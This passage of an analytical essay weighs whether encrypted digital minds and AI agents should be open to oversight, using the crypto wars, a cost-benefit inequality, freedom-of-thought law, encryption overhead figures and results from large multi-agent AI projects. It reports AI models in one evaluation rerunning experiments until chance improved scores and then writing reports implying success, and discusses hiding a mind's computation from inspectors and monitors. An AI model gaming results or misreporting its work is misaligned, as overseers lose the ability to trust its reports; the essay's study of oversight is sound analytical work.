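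Bostrom and Shulman also think that freedom of thought will need adapting for AIs with superhuman thinking abilities, much as campaign-finance laws restrict the free speech of billionaires. The comparison supports special rules for exceptionally capable minds, but it gives no reason to inspect an emulated accountant who thinks no better than other accountants.

### A larger risk and an old question

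In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with four earlier technologies, including encryption. He judged that the national security risks of spreading encryption products were "likely smaller in scale" than the risks people are considering for AI. Supporters of oversight can quote this, but it is a single line in a list, and no measurement supports it. It also compares risks that have a long record with risks that are partly speculative, and Vermeer found that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour of scenarios of nuclear catastrophe.

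He concluded from the crypto wars that policymakers should be wary of any control that depends on stopping the spread of software or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), not that governments should try key escrow again with more determination. Controls on physical things have generally worked better. This favours Bostrom and Shulman's proposal, which is about hardware. But it covers any hardware that could house a mind, so if ordinary computers ever become powerful enough, an overseer would have to watch almost everyone.

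In *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, Christakis and Swire (2026) consider whether the dispute over encrypted AI is new. They discuss Incognito Chat, announced by Meta in May 2026, which lets WhatsApp users talk to Meta's AI inside a secure enclave where Meta cannot read what either side writes. An ordinary messaging company relays what two people write to each other, but here Meta's own product writes half of the conversation. The company therefore "originates content it cannot inspect", which Christakis and Swire think has no real parallel in messages between people. The demand from governments would also be different, because they would be asking Meta to stay able to read its own chatbot's exchanges rather than to expose messages between users.

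Christakis and Swire also give the opposite reading. In both settings a company has chosen to encrypt, its users have chosen the encrypted service, and unencrypted alternatives are still on the market. The state wants to reverse the company's choice, so it has to show that the benefit to investigators justifies the loss of privacy and security for everyone whose conversations don't interest the police. On this reading, the dispute is about proportionality, as it has been since the 1990s.

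The two readings are compatible, because a question about proportionality can stay the same for thirty years and still get a different answer once the quantities being weighed have changed. Incognito Chat is only modest evidence that they have changed, because it forgets each conversation when the user leaves and a person is always there to read the answers. An encrypted mind with a memory could work on one project for months with no human reader, which would make the gap that Christakis and Swire describe much wider.

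### The sum

Proportionality can be written as an inequality. Oversight is worth its cost when

p × H × d > C

where p is the chance of a hidden catastrophe in a given year, H is the harm it would do, d is the share of that harm that oversight would prevent, and C is the yearly cost of oversight in abuse, breaches and lost freedom. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart apply the same method to counterterrorism. In an excerpt published by Nieman Watchdog, they define the benefit of a security measure as the probability of a successful attack, times the losses, times the reduction in risk.

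Abelson and colleagues examined only the costs, C, and expressly left the benefits aside. They thought a worldwide key recovery system might cost many billions of dollars, but otherwise described the costs in words because nobody had a workable economic model of them. Somebody could therefore accept all their findings about insiders, thieves and complexity, agree that key escrow for messages was a bad idea, and still favour access to minds.

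But a supporter of oversight can't raise H and keep C at its 1998 value. C is larger too, because stealing the key to a mind can give the thief the mind itself. The 1998 findings also affect d, since a system too complicated to run reliably may fail when an overseer needs it.

Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. It expresses every harm, including lost freedom, as an equivalent number of deaths.

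| | Encrypted messages | Encrypted minds |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of a hidden catastrophe per year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| H, deaths if it happens | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| d, share that oversight prevents | 20% | 20% |
| Benefit per year, p × H × d | 2 | 200 |
| C, cost per year | 50 | 100 |

Access to messages saves two lives a year and does as much harm as fifty deaths, so the engineers are right to oppose it. The catastrophe is ten times less likely with minds but a thousand times worse, so oversight of minds prevents more harm than it causes, even though it causes twice as much harm as access to messages.

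The result for minds is fragile. Oversight breaks even when d equals C/(p × H), which is 10% here. If skilled designers usually got past the inspector and d fell to 5%, the benefit would be 50 and oversight would do more harm than good. The same would happen if C rose above 200. C must include any weapon projects that thieves start with stolen keys.

Published estimates of p and H exist for a related danger, AI that helps people start epidemics. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* supposes that AI systems raise the share of science graduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also help them plan attacks. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. GovAI equates this increase with 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. That implies roughly 1.4 million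 deaths per epidemic, so the H in the example is not absurd. But the estimate covers AI systems in general, and only part of the risk would come from minds that nobody can read.

Oversight also has to be compared with safeguards that don't require an outsider to read a mind's thoughts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity predicted the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median forecast was 0.3%, or 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The latter fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models proprietary and stopped users from tricking those models into breaking their rules, and firms that make DNA to order had to screen customers and orders.

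That fall removes 68% of the risk. If similar measures cut p by the same proportion in the example, the benefit of reading minds would drop from 200 to 64, which would no longer justify oversight. So d should include only what oversight adds once other safeguards are in place. Supporters of oversight can reply that safeguards inside a model depend on whoever runs it, and that someone who ran an encrypted mind to get a weapon would remove them. Screening DNA orders would still work, but not against weapons that need no DNA.

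None of these forecasts deserves much confidence. Most participants did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. By April 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute and its partner SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched one.

### A difference of degree

The forecasts also raise a problem for the distinction between carrying knowledge and making it. Some virologists can already synthesise influenza, so an AI that taught everyone else to do it would be spreading existing knowledge, as a message does. The best available numbers estimate that danger, and they provide little information about weapons that nobody has yet imagined.

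Encrypted messages can also help people make new knowledge. A chemist and an engineer who have never met can exchange ideas over an end-to-end encrypted app until they have a design that neither could have produced alone. Their conversation creates the design, even though each message only carries information, and governments have put up with such conversations for years. An encrypted mind would do in one computation what the two did through many messages.

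Under current law, too, the origin of a design makes little difference. According to an analysis published by Just Security, US export controls on weapons define technical data by its purpose, so they apply equally whether an engineer wrote it, somebody photocopied it from a blueprint or a machine synthesised it. This is sensible, because a recipe for a poison is equally dangerous whatever its source.

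Supporters of oversight can concede all this, because the inequality requires only a difference in quantity. The chemist and the engineer had to find each other, and either might have gone to the police. Few people have their skills, and fewer want to use them to kill. A single mind with all the skills would remove most of these obstacles, which raises p. It would also leave investigators with fewer other places to look, which raises the value of seeing inside it. The case then depends on how much more one hidden mind could do than a few determined experts, and the distinction between carrying a plan and making one doesn't establish that.

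### When the harm is enormous

Even when H is very large, the case for oversight depends on p. Suppose the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people on Earth, and p is one in a million per year. Then p × H is 8,000, and with C at 100, oversight needs to prevent only 1.25% of the harm to be worthwhile. If p is one in a billion, p × H is 8, and even perfect oversight would do more harm than it prevented. No evidence now available could distinguish these two values of p, so anyone who can describe a terrible enough weapon can justify almost any intrusion by choosing the larger one.

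Something like this happened in the United States after the attacks of September 2001. Mueller and Stewart (2011) calculate that extra spending on domestic security exceeded a trillion dollars over the following decade. They accuse officials of "probability neglect" for concentrating on worst cases and giving too little thought to how likely these were.

The remedy is to demand evidence about d, and people looked for it in at least one case, the NSA programme that collected billing records for every telephone in the United States. Mueller and Stewart's *Secret without Reason and Costly without Accomplishment* (2014) recounts that one federal judge noted that the government had not cited a single imminent attack the programme had stopped. Eleven days later, another judge said its effectiveness could not seriously be disputed. A review group appointed by the president found no case in which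 the NSA could say with confidence that the outcome would have been different without the programme. Mueller and Stewart concluded that the costs considerably outweighed the benefits, even if the costs were quite small. The US privacy oversight board, PCLOB, reported that a narrower successor cost at least $100 million. Its specific benefit was quicker access to the records of a suspect's contacts' contacts.

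So officials can overrate d, and outsiders can sometimes correct them. An overseer of minds would be harder to check. Mueller and Stewart could study 53 cases of Islamist terrorism aimed at the United States, but a catastrophe designed by a hidden mind has never happened. If an inspector found nothing for twenty years, nobody would know whether it was deterring weapon designers, missing them or looking for something that did not exist.

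The cost of oversight might also be enormous. Bostrom and Shulman warn that exact copies of minds committed to enforcing a tyrant's rule could make that rule extremely stable. A government already able to read every digital mind would find this easier to achieve. Even a small chance of permanent tyranny could make C as overwhelming as H, and both sides of the inequality would then be guesses.

Inspecting fewer minds is one way to make it less of a guess. If tests could show which minds could design weapons, an overseer could inspect only those, keeping most of the benefit and avoiding most of the drawbacks. A narrow rule would also avoid some of the trouble that the engineers expected from universal coverage. But the tests would have to be done before a mind was encrypted, and a mind that could learn might become dangerous afterwards.

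Some people reject the whole calculation because they believe a pervasive system of government access is contrary to the basic principles of a free society and should not be built for that reason alone. Abelson and colleagues mention this view but set it aside. People who hold it refuse to put a number on the lost freedom in C, and they have to explain whether they would still refuse if a million lives were very likely at stake. Supporters of the calculation have a different problem. The inequality p × H × d > C doesn't depend on the mind being digital, so it would also apply to human brains once somebody could read them.

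## The comparison with the human mind, which no one can read

Calculations like p × H × d > C have so far left out human brains because nobody can read them. Every person is, in effect, already an encrypted mind. This suggests a third view of the dispute, in which an encrypted digital mind should be compared to a human being. People designed nerve gas, the hydrogen bomb and every other weapon of mass destruction. Governments vetted the designers, guarded their laboratories and controlled their materials. They could never check what the designers were thinking, and the world has so far survived without that ability.

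### What courts punish

Suppose Ann, the chemist, works out a new poison in her head and never mentions it. She has committed no crime, even if she spent a week hoping to use it. If she starts making the poison to kill someone, a court can convict her of an attempt, and if she and Ben agree to make it, they may be guilty of conspiracy. In both cases she has done something outside her own head, though for conspiracy it may be little more than talking.

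Legal scholars disagree about how clearly the law separates thoughts from acts. Mendlow (2020), in *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes*, argues that the legal system may already, in a sense, punish thought regularly, because some terrorism and hate-crime laws treat the intention behind an act almost as a separate wrong. He thinks the proper target is always the act. Jordan Wallace-Wolf, in the abstract of *Think Again* posted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, finds it puzzling that the law exempts intentions along with beliefs, since an intention aims at action and a belief does not. Someone overseeing minds that could design weapons would be looking for such intentions.

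### Article 18

The strongest legal protection for thoughts is in Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty that most states have joined. It gives everyone the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion. In *General Comment No. 22* (1993), the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, distinguishes having a thought or belief from manifesting a belief, for example by worshipping or teaching. A state may restrict manifestations by law where this is necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or other people's rights. National security is not one of these grounds, so a state cannot cite it to restrict even worship. A state may not restrict thought itself on any ground, even in a public emergency, and it may not compel anyone to reveal their thoughts.

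Messages get weaker protection, because Article 17 of the same treaty forbids only "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy and correspondence, so police with a proper warrant can open a letter. Privacy advocates who defend encrypted minds by citing the crypto wars are therefore relying on the weaker of the two rights.

The stronger right, freedom of thought, has hardly ever been the basis for deciding a case. *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021), a report by the UN special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, was the first comprehensive attempt within the UN to say what the right covers. More than a hundred national constitutions recognise it, but Shaheed found that the UN Human Rights Committee and the European Court of Human Rights had nearly always settled complaints on other grounds. He proposed four elements: nobody may force people to reveal their thoughts, punish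 them for their thoughts or alter their thoughts by improper means, and states may also have a duty to create conditions in which people can think freely. The ban on punishment extends to "unexecuted intentions". If courts applied Article 18 to digital people, which its drafters did not have in mind, a digital person who meant to build a weapon but did nothing about it would be as safe from punishment as Ann.

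The ban on forced disclosure is less absolute than it sounds. Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought* (2022) that courts require witnesses to say what they know about a crime. Lawyers usually treat this as a limit on freedom of expression, which includes a right to stay silent but allows exceptions. Yet a witness's memory is surely part of the witness's mind, so either the absolute right covers less than its wording suggests or courts around the world routinely violate it.

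### Principle or impossibility

A government gives up nothing by promising never to read minds that it has no way to read. If Article 18 is absolute only because nobody could test it, it gives little support for protecting digital minds, which their hosts can read unless someone encrypts them. But if it is absolute because of a principle, that principle should apply to digital minds too.

In *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?*, Mendlow (2018) considers three familiar explanations for the ban on punishing thought, including the difficulty of proving what somebody thought, and finds them all inadequate. He offers his own three-step argument from principle.

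1. A state may punish a type of wrong only if it may, in principle, use force to stop that wrong because it is a crime.
2. To stop a thought by force, the state would have to manipulate somebody's mind directly, which violates the person's right to mental integrity.
3. The state may therefore not punish thoughts.

Mendlow's argument doesn't depend on whether anyone can read minds, so it would protect a digital person from punishment for a thought and from an overseer who deleted the thought for being criminal. But an inspector who only looks does neither, so the argument doesn't cover inspection. Mendlow also leaves open whether a state may disrupt a thought because it poses a risk of imminent harm, which is the reason an overseer of minds that could design weapons would give.

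There is also a practical reason to wait until somebody acts, and better mind-reading would only partly remove it. Suppose that in a population of a million, one person in a hundred has thought through how to poison a reservoir, as a novelist or a water engineer might, and one person in the million will try it. A perfect search of everyone's thoughts for such plans would find 10,000 people, 9,999 of whom would never try it. Reading their intentions as well would shorten the list, but it would still include people who later changed their minds.

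An absolute right needs more support than this. Ligthart and colleagues observe that moral philosophers usually defend rights by appealing to their consequences, to what people would agree to in a hypothetical contract, or to common intuitions about particular cases. Rights defended in these ways tend to give way in extreme cases, such as when infringing them could avert a catastrophe. Kant's ethics may yield absolute rights, but it also seems to forbid lying to save a life, a prohibition most people reject. Ligthart and colleagues also cite Simon McCarthy-Jones, who can imagine a judge issuing a warrant for a mental search.

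Brain-reading technology now gives some evidence of what governments will do when keeping the promise means giving something up. *Mind over machine* (Lennon, 2025) describes a 2024 UN conference in Geneva at which a young man in Portugal, who could not move his body, answered questions through a device that turned his thoughts into speech. He wanted the device to work, so this doesn't show that anyone could read an unwilling person's thoughts. But the legal scholars cited in *Cognitive Compelling Interests* already argue that we can no longer assume freedom of thought is safe because reading minds is physically impossible.

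In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It endorses freedom of thought, but its specific rules allow exceptions. States should prevent "arbitrary and/or unlawful surveillance of mental states", and anyone who collects neural data should have either the person's explicit consent or a legal basis, except in a life-threatening medical emergency. The quoted phrase closely follows the wording of Article 17, which protects letters. A statute that let police scan a suspect's brain under a warrant might count as a legal basis, though it would also have to satisfy the Recommendation's other principles. The Recommendation is not binding, but according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, regulators could cite it when enforcing existing privacy law.

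This is suggestive, but UNESCO's rules cover headbands that measure brain waves and data on heart rate, and governments might well be stricter about a machine that could read whole sentences from an unwilling person's mind. A 2025 report to the UN Human Rights Council on the right to privacy proposes tighter limits, which would allow neural data to be processed only for health and scientific research and so rule out police use. The Council has since asked states for information on neurotechnology in the administration of justice, according to GESDA's *Neurotechnology and the Governance of the Mind*, so the question is still open.

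The protection of thought probably has two parts with different foundations. The ban on punishing or altering thoughts rests on a principle that should survive any advance in technology. The ban on reading thoughts, which defenders of encrypted minds need more, exists in good part because nobody could read them, and governments began to make exceptions almost as soon as that started to change.

### A message has no rights

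None of this helps a digital mind unless the mind matters morally. Bostrom and Shulman propose a principle of substrate non-discrimination, under which two minds that work the same way and have the same experiences have equal moral status, whether they run on neurons or silicon. Under a companion principle, the same is true of beings that differ only in how they came to exist. Under these principles, a faithful emulation of Ann's brain would matter as much as Ann. An AI system without experiences would gain nothing from them, and reading it would invade only its users' privacy. The message is still a reasonable comparison for such a system, at least as far as rights go.

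A message is a poor comparison for an emulated person, and this time the difference favours privacy. Reading Ann's letter may wrong Ann and Ben, but the letter has no interests of its own. Ann also chose what to put in it. An inspector with full access to her mind would see temptations, half-formed suspicions and grief that she never meant to share with anyone. The engineers opposed key escrow because of what happens when access is leaked or abused, but with a person, the access itself may be a wrong even if nothing leaks.

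Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, make this point with an imaginary emulation called Emma, whom a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make sure she is safe, the company monitors her thoughts constantly, usually without her knowledge. Bradley and Saad compare her to a citizen of a futuristic totalitarian state. The company might edit her until she agreed to the monitoring, but Bradley and Saad argue that consent obtained by deception and brainwashing would not excuse it. Emma's treatment is far worse than inspection alone, since the company also erases her memories and rewrites her goals. An automated inspector that reported a single verdict would wrong her less, though perhaps the improvement would be smaller than its designers hoped.

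Bostrom and Shulman add that equal moral status does not always require equal treatment. Digital minds are much easier to copy than humans, for example, so they may need different rules about reproduction. They apply this principle to freedom of thought too, which they propose adapting for AIs whose thinking abilities are superhuman. A mind that surpassed every human at running a warehouse robot but reasoned like an ordinary person would therefore keep the ordinary right.

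Their exception for "mind crime" goes further, because it would apply to harms that never leave a mind. They also suggest that an AI able to accurately model someone's inner thoughts from public behaviour might violate that person's privacy merely by thinking. Only an inspector could find a victim of mind crime, who is inside the mind, but a design for a poison hurts nobody until something leaves the mind, and an overseer could try to catch it then. Permission to look for victims would therefore not justify a search for weapon designs, although an inspector who was already inside might find it hard to ignore one.

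### One Ann, a thousand Anns and something else

Suppose Ann now exists only as an emulation, a single copy that thinks at human speed inside a sealed home like Christiano's. A person is still the best comparison for her. She knows as much about poisons as she did before, and if nobody had the right to read her thoughts last year, it is hard to see how scanning her brain could have given anyone that right.

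The comparison does not fit perfectly, because the human Ann could hardly have finished a serious weapon design in her head. She would have filled notebooks, run calculations and consulted colleagues, and police with a warrant could have searched her office and questioned the colleagues. The digital Ann's sealed home contains private storage and computers, so encryption hides her notes and calculations as well as her thoughts. Shaheed reports that some people regard diaries and search histories as part of a person's thinking, but for now these have only the qualified protection of privacy law. To treat the digital Ann exactly like the human one, an engineer would have to seal her mind and leave her files open to a warrant. The skull marks that boundary for humans, but a digital person might move it by enlarging her own memory until she no longer needed files.

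Suppose that somebody runs a thousand copies of Ann, all much faster than the original. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably run at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. They leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice, and the answer affects what freedom of thought protects. If the copies are a thousand people, their messages to each other are correspondence, which a court can order opened, and their agreement to make a weapon is a conspiracy. If they are all one Ann, the same messages are her private thoughts, and an absolute right to freedom of thought would protect them even though the copies are in practice a research institute.

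It would be odd to let a puzzle about personal identity decide that. A laboratory is the better comparison for the thousand Anns. Its staff have private thoughts, but the laboratory has to account for what it works on. Bostrom and Shulman likewise suggest that closely related copies might share rights and responsibilities. An overseer could then inspect the traffic between copies and leave each copy's mind alone, though if the copies encrypted that traffic end to end, the dispute of the original crypto wars would return. In a human laboratory, somebody may also object to the project and report it. The thousand Anns lack that safeguard because they all began with the same conscience.

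Substrate non-discrimination applies to beings with the same functionality, so it doesn't settle what we would owe a mind that far surpassed every human chemist. Such a mind's claims might be stronger than a human's, since Shulman and Bostrom take seriously the possibility of minds with superhuman moral status. But human history can't reassure us about leaving it unread, because nobody has ever lived alongside a mind like that. Supporters of oversight have the better comparison here, which is to something like a laboratory that stores deadly viruses. Governments inspect those laboratories because of what could go wrong there, even when they don't suspect the owners of a crime.

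Bradley and Saad would object that being able to do harm doesn't make a mind guilty. They compare destroying Emma during her testing to assassinating innocent scientists because their skills could cause a catastrophe if misused. But reading a mind is much milder than killing it, and governments already impose checks on innocent people who work with dangerous materials. If the superhuman mind is a person, the objection works better as an argument about what the inspectors owe it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that misaligned AIs may deserve compensation for restrictions made for public safety, perhaps after the most dangerous period has passed.

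### Where the three views part

Someone could accept all three verdicts and still not know what to do about a particular encrypted mind, because outsiders may be unable to tell which case it is. A sealed home with one slow Ann might look much like a home with something cleverer. People also expect different answers to four mostly factual questions, depending on whether they start from messages, weapons or human beings.

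- **How much could one hidden mind do?** If it could do about as much as one human expert, societies have long experience of leaving such minds unread. If it could do the work of a whole weapons programme, that experience is of little use.
- **What would it still need from outside?** A legal system that waits for people to act depends on there being something they must do, such as buying materials or recruiting help, before anyone gets hurt.
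- **Could investigators detect a dangerous project without reading the mind?** Privacy advocates have to hope so, since their claim that the police can bear the loss of access depends on other methods.
- **Could an overseer inspect the mind safely?** If inspection always creates something that a thief could steal, the engineers' objections apply with full force. If it doesn't, the remaining objection is that the thoughts may belong to somebody.

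## Scale and speed: how much expert work one hidden mind could do

Societies have always done without reading individual experts' minds, so a lot depends on whether a hidden digital mind would do the work of one expert or of thousands. A human chemist working in secret does one chemist's work in a year, but the owner of a digital chemist can copy it, speed it up and run it day and night. A short formula gives the quantity of work, though not its quality.

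### The work formula

expert work = copies × speed × time ÷ slowdown from encryption

Speed is relative to a human expert, and the slowdown is the factor by which encryption multiplies the computing needed for each thought.

Suppose Ben runs a thousand copies of a digital chemist for 30 days, each thinking ten times as fast as a human. They do 1,000 × 10 × 30 = 300,000 expert-days of work, or about 820 years. If Ben encrypts them with a method that slows them a hundredfold and buys no extra hardware, they do 3,000 expert-days, or about 8 years.

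Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, opened in April 1943 and tested one 27 months later. Its technical staff grew throughout, but if it averaged about 1,000 people, they put in some 2,250 years of work. In a month without encryption, Ben does 820 years of work, a little over a third of that total. If the copies never rest, those 820 years amount to 7.2 million hours, more than the roughly 5.6 million that a thousand people working 48 hours a week would have put in at Los Alamos. With the hundredfold slowdown from encryption, Ben's month is equivalent to eight people working for a year.

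But eight people working for a year may be more than enough to design a weapon. In the Nth Country Experiment, which ended in 1967, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design in about three person-years. They already knew that such bombs worked, and they didn't have to build one, whereas much of the effort at Los Alamos went into making and measuring things. So the headcount of a whole programme overstates how much thinking a design needs, at least for a weapon that has already been invented.

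### What encryption costs

The slowdown is the least certain number in the formula. In *Secure homes for digital people*, Christiano guessed that homomorphic encryption would eventually slow a computation by a factor of 100 to 1,000. He wrote that a factor of 2 would not surprise him for his whole scheme, which combines several techniques, but that 10 or 10,000 was also quite plausible.

Current systems are slower than nearly all of these guesses. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, ran GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and kept even the choice of each new word encrypted. One Nvidia H100 chip took 544 seconds to produce each token, which is a word or part of one. Without encryption, such a chip can easily produce a hundred tokens a second from a model this small, so encryption made it more than 50,000 times slower. *Cachemir*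 (2026) reports 1.61 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B, a model some sixty times larger. That is about 10,000 times slower, again assuming a hundred tokens a second without encryption, but somebody outside the encryption has to supply each token in that system.

Engineers are quickly reducing the computing time. Kanpak and Unat's improvements cut the time per token from 4,715 seconds to 544. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that processed a 128-token text with Llama-3-8B in 366 seconds, four and a half times as fast as an earlier method on the same hardware. But both systems hide only the user's text and leave the model's weights readable. That might be enough for Ben if he used a model that anyone can download. It would not protect an emulated person, whose weights would be a large part of who they are. Hiding the weights as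 well would take more computation.

Extra hardware can make up for some of the slowdown, but mostly by adding copies. Kanpak and Unat found that spreading one encrypted model over two or four chips shortened each step by only 11% to 13%. By contrast, an owner who doesn't need encryption can pay for speed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists an option that generates text up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price. With homomorphic encryption, Ben could buy more slow copies, but they would be a poor substitute for one fast copy if each step of the work depends on the last.

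Secure enclaves can run a model with little loss of speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that running a language model inside an enclave on H100 chips reduced its output by 4% to 8%. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) put the loss on newer chips at 1% to 3% with careful configuration and 30% to 40% with standard settings. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, but the two results broadly agree.

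The table applies these figures to Ben's 820 years of work.

| Method | Slowdown | Expert work left |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave, well configured | 1.01 to 1.09 | 760 to 810 years |
| Christiano's whole scheme, hopeful guess | 2 | 410 years |
| Homomorphic encryption, Christiano's guess | 100 to 1,000 | 8 years to 10 months |
| Christiano's whole scheme, pessimistic guess | 10,000 | 30 days |
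| GPT-2 small, measured by Kanpak and Unat | over 50,000 | under 6 days |

Hiding a mind is thus extremely expensive only if its owner relies on mathematics alone. An owner who trusts the chip's manufacturer can do it for almost nothing, and one with a large enough private data centre could keep outsiders away without any encryption. Supporters of oversight therefore can't count on the slowdown to keep hidden minds small, and privacy advocates can't promise that it will.

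### What large teams of AI agents have done

AI companies have already run many copies of one model together on hard intellectual work. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, but a computer can check a proof only after someone spells out every step in a language such as Lean. People expected this to take years, but dozens of agents, all running the same Claude model, did it in 11 days with occasional instructions from one researcher.

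A larger project followed in October. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and about 100 mathematicians wrote roughly 15,000 pages to prove that the list is complete. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced a computer-checked version of the proof in 24 days. Han Yangmei (2026) notes in the newspaper *China Science Daily* that 15 people took six years to put just one part of the classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem, into checkable form. That is up to 90 person-years of work, depending on how much of their time they gave it.

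Both teams translated proofs that people had already found, which is easier than finding them. AI can also produce new mathematics, as it did in the work on the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic contrasts with its Fermat project. So in at least one field, the idea that a team of copies could do decades of expert work in a month is no longer speculative.

The same projects show that the formula gives an upper limit. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that 1,000 agents later reproduced the Fermat proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher directing them. They had a head start, including 47 lemmas (intermediate results) from the earlier proof, and finished about nine times as fast as the first team. But they ran for 28,700 agent-hours, while the first team's "dozens" of agents ran for at most 26,400, even if there were a hundred of them. Since the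 thousand agents generated only a third as much text, many of them probably spent much of the time waiting, which the formula counts as work because it multiplies copies by hours.

Coordination can fail much more badly. When Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had agents lock shared files while working on them, twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests in which groups of four agents, each given different facts, had to make a decision. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups of most models chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, because the agents failed to share what only they knew or gave in to the apparent consensus. Groups of the strongest model, Claude Mythos 5, reached about 85%, so this obstacle may be temporary.

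Copies also tend to have the same ideas. When 30 agents in one of Anthropic's experiments began building a game together, 18 of them independently chose the same name for their part of the project. A standard formula from statistics indicates what such similarity costs. If the errors of N experts have a correlation of ρ, the average of their judgements is only as reliable as the average of

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

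independent experts. For a thousand copies with a correlation of just 0.1, that comes to about ten. Nobody has measured ρ for a team of weapon designers, and the copies could still divide up a long job. But they would be much worse at catching each other's mistakes than a thousand strangers.

### Problems that a computer can check

Mathematics makes up for this weakness because a computer can catch the mistakes. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. Without a checker, the whole proof has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of being right. With one, the agent redoes each faulty step and reaches a correct proof after one or two extra attempts. Poor judgement matters little if the agent occasionally has a good idea, because the checker will reject the bad ones.

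Other tasks share this property. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had 18 models try to improve the training of a small language model in 153 autonomous runs, some lasting eight days. It considered the task a useful test partly because of its "tight feedback loop", in which each attempt soon gets a score. Most research has no such score, and results there have been much weaker.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Their methods were scored, but improving them required a new idea. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after Epoch adjusted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until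 they got better numbers by chance, then wrote reports that implied success.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, left the question more open. They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 for model use and further money for experiments. The researchers who had written those papers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on tiny datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent. This is a problem for the work formula, which assumes that more time produces more work, because the agents failed to make full use of the time and money they already had.

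Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. The evidence is also ageing, because both tests mainly used models that their makers have since replaced, and Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored higher on Epoch's test, though probably because it remembered the human method. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, a group that tests AI models, reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing rapidly and becoming harder to measure. A claim that hidden minds are safe because AI lacks research judgement could therefore be out of date within months.

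For now, though, the gap between checkable and open-ended work matters a great deal for weapons, because no program can certify that a new poison will work and laboratory tests are slow. Ben, who knows no chemistry, would also have to decide whether to believe the mind. If it resembled the models in Epoch's test, it might give him a confident report on a design that didn't work, and having 820 years of expert work would not help him detect the error.

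AI models can generate untested ideas quickly. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes a drug-discovery model that listed some 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in under six hours, nearly two a second. The researchers did not make the molecules to test them, so the study doesn't show how many of the new candidates are as poisonous as predicted, whether anyone could produce them, or whether they would be useful as weapons. Many toxic chemicals were also already known before 2022.

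Attacks on software are closer to mathematics, because a program can often check within seconds whether an attack has worked. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source software projects, reviewed each other's findings and passed them to another agent for a final decision. They found 266 vulnerabilities. Causing a blackout takes much more than finding a flaw in a program, and an attacker can't easily rehearse on somebody else's power grid. Even so, if a hidden mind ever matches the output of a whole weapons programme, it will probably do so first with cyberweapons. Fears about a hidden mind designing chemical weapons depend more on abilities that AI systems have yet to show.

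### Many experts under one will

Even if a thousand copies of a digital mind did no more work than a thousand people, only one mind would have to agree to it. Suppose that 99 in 100 chemists would refuse to help Ben make a poison. To recruit ten, he would have to approach about a thousand, and any who refused might report him. If he persuades one digital chemist and then copies it, every copy starts out willing.

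The owner can also choose which mind to copy. Bostrom and Shulman expect it will become possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, and they warn that one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. They are concerned with democracy and the minds' own welfare, but the point also applies to weapons. Few humans are willing to help with mass murder, but an owner with one willing digital mind can make as many copies of it as the hardware allows.

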